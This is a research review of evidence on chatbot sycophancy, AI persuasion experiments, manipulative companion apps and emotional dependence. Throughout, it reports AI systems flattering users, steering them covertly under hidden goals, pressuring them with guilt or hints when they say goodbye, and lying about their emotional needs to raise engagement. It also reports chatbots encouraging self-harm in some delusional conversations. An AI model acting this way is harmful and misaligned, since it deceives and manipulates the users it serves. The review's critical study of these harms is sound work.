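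OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers weren't explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the A/B results were good. The testers' doubts turned out to be more reliable than those results.

This is good evidence for the incentive view, because it involved real users and an ordinary commercial product, and the model changed in the predicted direction. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it wasn't a clean experiment. There is also no sign that GPT-4o had learned to single out vulnerable users. Its flattery was so widespread that many people noticed and complained, which helped end it within days. If a chatbot manipulated only one user in fifty, most users would have nothing to complain about.

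In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if OpenAI asks people later whether the advice was good for them, but it could make the problem worse if the company judges satisfaction by whether people come back. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender shifted users' preferences more when it optimized for long-term engagement.

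### Complaints about sycophancy after the withdrawal

Users kept complaining about sycophancy after OpenAI withdrew the update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some people were irritated by replies that began by praising their question. Others described more serious problems. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT, by then using GPT-5, gave them illness statistics when asked and then offered more, which made the anxiety worse.

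Some users had tested ChatGPT themselves by giving it deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or asking another chatbot the same question. One startup founder found that ChatGPT supported every proposal, however weak.

The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 1.4% mentioned addiction. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT flatters people, because the researchers used words related to sycophancy to find the posts and estimated the percentages by counting words. Users' memories may also be unreliable. One user claimed that the April version of GPT-4o was objective and that only versions after May were too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with the update that OpenAI withdrew in April.

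Not everyone objected to affirming replies. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often wanted them and felt that they helped, so the researchers argue against removing this behaviour entirely. They also cite research which found that AI systems agreed with users far more than people did, even about deceiving or manipulating someone, and that this validation made users less willing to repair their relationships. A thumbs up records only that the user liked the reply, so it can't show whether the validation was helpful or harmful.

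## How far conversation with AI moves people, in experiments and in ordinary use

How much harm a manipulative chatbot could do depends on how far a conversation can sway someone. Researchers have mostly measured this in politics, by paying people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy. In these experiments, AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. But when researchers had a chatbot argue covertly during eight weeks of everyday use, it changed opinions about a tenth as much as one open conversation did.

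### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from personalisation, but they also varied the models' size, training and instructions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one side. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

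Conversations with GPT-4o moved people by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power in pre-training added only about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be about the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

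The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. Like Chai, they used the reward model to pick the best of several possible replies at each turn, in this case at least 12. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained for release gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

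Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got nearly the opposite result with written texts. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. A small Llama model wrote some of the texts after one, two or three stages of training. The first stage used conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise refused to write persuasively. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's minds more than the other.

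The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The third added almost nothing, and texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones. But the second stage's gain is relative to a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy blog, so part of it may come from better arguments. The two studies leave it unclear which training method works best, but both found that extra training can make a small model noticeably more persuasive. This matters because many people could run such a model themselves.

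The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that simple instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point larger effect.

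When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
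| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Someone talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a side effect of making many claims. But if a company rewarded a chatbot only for changing minds, nothing in the chatbot's training would discourage false claims.

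### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to argue using information.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let them choose the policies for debate, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered them the chance to win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

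| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimated that even the best individual human was 4 points behind the AI.

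Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. These are much larger changes than political campaigns usually achieve.

The AI also raised more money than canvassers. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations.

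Most of the effect on opinion faded. When the researchers contacted everyone again five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the policy conversations answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation rarely changes someone's views permanently, but a chatbot that people use every day could repeat its arguments.

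### The advantage of speed and volume

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI replied in less than a second, with 294 words on average. To find out how much these differences in speed and length mattered, the researchers had AI models write messages about as long as the debaters', and delayed each one by about 92 seconds.

With these restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

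The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in how much 13 groups of human and AI persuaders changed people's opinions. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI was not significantly more persuasive than the humans. Persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

This is good evidence that AI beat the experts by providing more information rather than through special insight into people's weaknesses. But the restrictions changed the AI's speed, the length of its replies and the number of its claims at the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, fast replies may also give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. They also told the AI to argue with information, so they didn't test how well it could persuade people by exploiting fear or shame.

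It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, which would let a chatbot tailor its case without knowing anything about them. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. The first two explanations are compatible with persuasion, in which people weigh reasons. The third is closer to manipulation, especially if a company trains a chatbot to exploit this tendency.

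People may not be able to weigh a persuader's reasons very well. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying or making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion. The mechanisms for checking plausibility that Mercier describes don't seem to have helped participants much with unfamiliar claims about policy.

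Outside such experiments, people usually know they are talking to an AI, and this could make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they may see little point in arguing. Someone who stops arguing for this reason may also stop looking for flaws in what the AI tells them.

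### Telling a model to manipulate

Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants learned about a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment, or a choice between two food supplements.

A third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky investment, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information. The rest read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

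The researchers measured whether people strengthened an existing belief or switched sides. They also gave people opportunities to act, such as signing a petition or putting their bonus into the investment. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants only learned this afterwards.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
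|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs | Both got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not to donate |
| Investment | Both versions changed more beliefs | Both got more people to invest their bonus, but not to seek advice |
| Health | The manipulative version got more people to switch sides | No clear effect |

The manipulative version used tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but the two were about equally effective on that subject. In the investment task, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs more often but was no better at getting people to switch sides or invest their bonus.

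Some of the tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more often when it attacked other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the chance of false positives.

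The effects in the health task may have been low partly because participants found the model repetitive and less helpful there, possibly due to its safety training. The cards were also more persuasive than in the other tasks, perhaps because they claimed to quote reviews from focus groups. It is therefore hard to conclude that people are better at resisting manipulation about their health.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But the researchers combined the experimental groups before comparing countries, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus, regardless of who asks.

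### Advice from agents with hidden aims

In the DeepMind experiments, a model with a hidden goal often did about as well without manipulative tactics as with them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar when people asked for advice. They gave 233 participants imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One of the harmful fitness trackers was cheap at first but came with a subscription that eventually exceeded the user's budget.

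Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o tried to help. A second had a hidden aim and earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Version | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of handling an emotional problem |
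|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% for harmful purchases with the helpful version, which would make the difference somewhat smaller.

The list of tactics added almost nothing, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. When asked for feedback on the purchases, 29% of participants who had talked to the third version, which had the list, mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the second. Large majorities still found both versions helpful. The third version mostly used pleasant tactics, such as charm and making people feel good, and relied much less on guilt.

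Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim alone is enough to influence people. This goes a little too far, because the second version also had participants' personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with them. GPT-4o may also have learned many manipulation tactics from its training data, which would leave little for the list of tactics to add.

The participants also had nothing to lose, because they were reading about someone else's budget. The products they chose between had no brand names, so they couldn't look up reviews or draw on past experience. They may have followed advice that they would have checked before spending their own money. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who may be easier to manipulate.

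The experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues both suggest that a chatbot's goal matters more than its tactics. A lender's chatbot might do considerable harm just by praising the lender's loan and leaving out the alternatives. Filters that look for guilt trips or false urgency could easily miss this.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

The researchers chose the subject in all these experiments, but in everyday use people choose it themselves. They soon notice if a chatbot keeps changing it. In May 2025, for instance, users noticed immediately when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics.

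In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot service with web search, a phone app and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

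For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view of UBI whenever the subject would come up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the same service without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of those groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

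Participants answered three questions about universal basic income on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved their answers by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36.

A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer is from the group's average. Here it was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale, so 0.36 standard deviations is about half a point and 0.034 is about a twentieth of a point. If answers follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move a person in the exact middle past about 14 people in 100, and eight weeks of covert persuasion would move them past about one.

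The open conversation had a little over ten times the effect of the covert persuasion (0.36 versus 0.034). The researchers estimated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift about 21 votes in 100. The covert persuasion would shift about one, which could be due to chance.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up UBI, and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, even though the researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to work, money and AI. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested some economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of UBI.

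They estimated the effect on the people it did reach by dividing the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received a persuasive conversation, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This calculation assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never received the argument. The result is twice the average effect, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

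Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but the chatbot might have made a covert argument weeks before the final survey. They therefore looked separately at people who had given the chatbot a chance to make one in the 24 hours before that survey.

| Group | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 |
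| Those it reached | 0.068 |
| Those it reached, among people who gave it an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Everyone assigned to one open conversation | 0.36 |

The estimate roughly doubles twice, reducing the tenfold gap to about two and a half to one. The third figure is less reliable than the others, because people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from everyone else, but it suggests that the tenfold gap comes from several moderate disadvantages. The last may be a weaker argument, since the covert chatbot typically devoted 54 words to UBI when the subject came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

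In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In a separate experiment by Velez and colleagues, single conversations about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 5 and by 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2.

Covert persuasion also worked better when people had a reason to discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For some participants, the chatbot secretly presented social media more favourably. This moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people who got a balanced account, and a good part of the effect remained three weeks later.

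More exposure to the arguments about UBI didn't clearly make them more persuasive. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but didn't change their views more. The weekly surveys didn't show a growing effect either. But the overall effect was so small that a difference between these groups would have been hard to detect.

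The covert group was slightly more likely than the group that had neither kind of persuasion to think the service was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group trusted the service just as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this would risk losing users, but the risk looks fairly modest in these results.

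The experiment may overstate what covert persuasion would achieve in politics, because few people have firm opinions on UBI and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It may also understate the effect. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard. A determined company could also train its chatbot to persuade instead of relying on instructions, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, and it would have more than eight weeks.

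### Looking for effects in the world

Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI is not yet superhuman at persuasion, because he would expect visible effects by now and sees none. He argues that AI can win debates but can't make people listen. He thinks this matters beyond politics because persuasion is one of the few skills without clear right answers for which people can compare test results with real-world effects.

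Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a more moderate judgement, ranking AI at persuasion somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a typical salesperson or diplomat. The ranking covers a much broader skill than debating, at which AI has beaten world champions. This skill includes building relationships, attracting attention and changing what whole groups of people believe. Linch accepts that experiments may underestimate AI, partly because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting it lie as freely as a fraudster would. But Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments.

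The covert chatbot's estimated effect of one vote in 100 is smaller than the margin of error in an ordinary opinion poll. Velez and colleagues barely detected its effect on attitudes, even in a randomised experiment with thousands of people. If a company made a similar change to a popular chatbot, nobody could find the effect by looking at polls or election results, although it could decide a close election. Outsiders would have a better chance of catching the company by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had changed.

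The lack of visible effects also doesn't show that AI persuasion fails, because it's possible that nobody has seriously tried to use it. A company that controls a popular chatbot has the best opportunity to influence its users, but it may have little interest in their views on most policies. It has a much clearer interest in what they buy and how often they come back.

Politics may also be the hardest subject on which to change people's minds. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Most people already have views on the parties, and those who raise politics are likely to have the firmest opinions. Someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy has no such loyalty and has chosen the subject themselves. A shopping assistant or a lender's chatbot therefore hardly faces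 the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment, which was finding a chance to bring up the subject.

Such a chatbot may be less effective than the one in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, because a real buyer can read reviews, ask a friend or return the product. To know how much these protections help, researchers would have to follow people spending their own money over several weeks, and compare a chatbot with a hidden aim to one without.

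They would also need to consider people's relationship with the chatbot. In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion had an estimated effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who already trusted the service, compared with 0.021 on everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance, and four weeks of planning trips and checking facts is not much time to build trust. Barnes's comparison was with a spouse, and some people talk to companion chatbots every day for months.

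## Attachment and emotional pressure in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a supportive listener. Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai specialise in this, but people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

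### What the person feels

People can become deeply attached to these chatbots. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told her chatbot she felt "really guilty" for not spending as much time with it as she thought she should have. She had earlier credited it with helping to keep her alive. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology the researchers asked about, though less than a pet.

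Nobody has settled whether a chatbot feels anything in return. Its statements are poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who have feelings, and developers then trained it to give replies that people liked. A chatbot would probably write "I missed you" whether or not it had missed anyone. The user spends time and money on the relationship, and may grieve if the company changes or closes the product.

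A user's attachment gives a companion chatbot influence even if it never argues for anything. A lender's chatbot has to make a case for its loan, but a companion can discourage someone from cancelling a subscription just by sounding hurt. Using guilt to stop someone leaving is manipulative even if the chatbot does feel something, and if it feels nothing, the expression of hurt is also deceptive.

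Liesl Yearsley, who ran the chatbot company Cognea from 2007 to 2014, noticed this influence long before today's language models. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she writes that people wanted to keep the illusion that the software cared about them, even when it was playing a banker or fitness coach. She says her company could double sales, or raise use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. She gives no data for these figures, but researchers have since tested a simpler kind of emotional pressure.

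### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A company can use a farewell to tell that someone is about to leave.

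The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and never did this.

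Regular users may see more or less pressure than this. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their fans enjoy it. De Freitas and his co-authors don't know whether the companies asked for such replies, rewarded them in training, or got them by accident.

The researchers tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 people talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five messages modelled on the apps' own. People could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

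| Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something more to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
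| Claims to exist only for the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five messages kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The most effective was the hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which added about 82 seconds. That is little time for one person, but across a million goodbyes it would add up to about 23,000 hours.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five kinds of pressure, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because many angry replies were brief protests. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so the evidence about their reasons is weaker than the evidence that they stayed.

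The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to the pressure. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person answered politely, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Many people apparently felt they couldn't just leave a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a close relationship. Guilt may depend on one, since the user who apologised for neglecting her chatbot had a much longer history with it than anyone had with Jessie.

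Finally, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating on a 100-point scale was 74 for the message about grabbing the user's arm, 70 for the one about existing only for the user, and 46 for a neutral farewell. The hint averaged only 43, although people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that tested all these messages for the one that kept people talking longest without driving them away would therefore choose the hint.

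### Romance in delusional conversations

The consequences can be much worse than a delayed goodbye. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots showed delusional thinking, such as a belief that they had supernatural powers. The users or their families had reported psychological harm, many through a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which isn't specifically a companion chatbot.

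The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them. In a sample, its labels matched those of the majority of human judges about 78% of the time. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The researchers then tested whether particular kinds of message predicted longer conversations. Their model was roughly

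log(messages remaining) = a + b × romantic + c × position

where "romantic" is 1 for a romantic message and 0 for any other, and "position" is how far through the conversation the message comes. If b is 0.69, a romantic message predicts twice as many remaining messages, because e^0.69 is about 2. The actual estimate was more than double, whether the message came from the user or the chatbot. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient predicted conversations more than 50% longer.

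This is only a correlation, and a lonely person may be more likely both to express love and to talk for hours. The study also has no comparison group of people who had romantic conversations and came to no harm. Researchers would have to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random to show that romance prolongs conversations.

The chatbots were also unreliable in a crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

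Several families have gone to court over similar cases. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used its chatbots. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Moore and colleagues cite these cases as background to their research. It is difficult to establish from conversations alone whether a chatbot caused the alleged harm, because people in crisis often have other serious problems.

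### Randomised trials of warmer chatbots

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's behaviour at random. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding it to a Llama model produced a chatbot that joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

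In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their sadness grew over the month, even as they felt less understood.

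Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, because people can keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants showed this pattern. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person developed it. When the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one more person for every 11. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a dependency profile, but they based it on trends in people's ratings over a month, so it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

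Appeal and attachment both peaked when the warmth vector was added at half strength, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as their chatbot at 0.28 of full strength. A developer that gradually made its chatbot warmer to increase engagement would therefore move towards the level that creates the most attachment.

After four weeks, the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. However, people who had talked to them rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed and 5 points higher on whether they believed it really was conscious. A warm manner can therefore make a chatbot's apparent feelings more believable without any argument that they are real.

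### Loneliness and heavy use

That trial compared chatbots with each other, so it can't show whether people would be better off without one. Two other trials varied how much people used AI.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, calls the study one of the largest tests so far of whether chatbots relieve loneliness. The group asked to talk to an AI found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

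In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the exact middle past about 4 people in 100. Most of them had mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so attachment probably isn't the main explanation. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. But everyone knew whether they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers.

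The evidence on heavy use is weaker, because people usually decide how much to talk. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the topics and whether people typed or spoke, but not the amount of use.

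Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and those who did tended to become lonelier. That study didn't assign people to use chatbots either, but its results fit those of the French trial.

### When a false report keeps someone talking

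A companion chatbot can also mislead people about their own feelings. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this would increase engagement. In the model, a user is unsure whether they need emotional support. The chatbot has this information and tells the user either that they need support or that they are fine. The user keeps talking only if they think the probability that they need support is high enough.

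Suppose 30% of users need support, and each user will talk only if the probability is at least 50%. If the chatbot tells them nothing, they all leave. Now suppose it always reports real need, but also falsely reports need to a share q of the users who are fine. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who receives this message really needs support is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This is exactly 50% when q is 3/7, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 users, the chatbot would correctly tell 300 that they need support and falsely tell another 300 the same. Each of these 600 people has an even chance of needing support, which is just enough to keep them talking, so engagement is 60%. If the chatbot lied any more often, users would stop acting on its reports.

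In this example, a user gains 0.5 by talking when they need support or leaving when they don't, and nothing otherwise.

| What the chatbot reports | Users who keep talking | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.35 |
| Always the truth | 30% | 0.50 |
| Real need, plus false need 43% of the time | 60% | 0.35 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies don't make users worse off, which is true only in comparison with a chatbot that tells users nothing. The paper treats truthful reports as if they would also produce no engagement, but the 30% who need support would keep talking if they could trust the chatbot. Compared with honesty, lying doubles engagement and cuts the benefit to users by 30%.

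The model assumes that the chatbot detects people's feelings perfectly, and that users know how often it lies and calculate the probabilities correctly. Real chatbots detect feelings less accurately, but their users may be more trusting than the model assumes. If users believed that the chatbot was always honest, it could keep all of them talking by telling everyone that they needed support.

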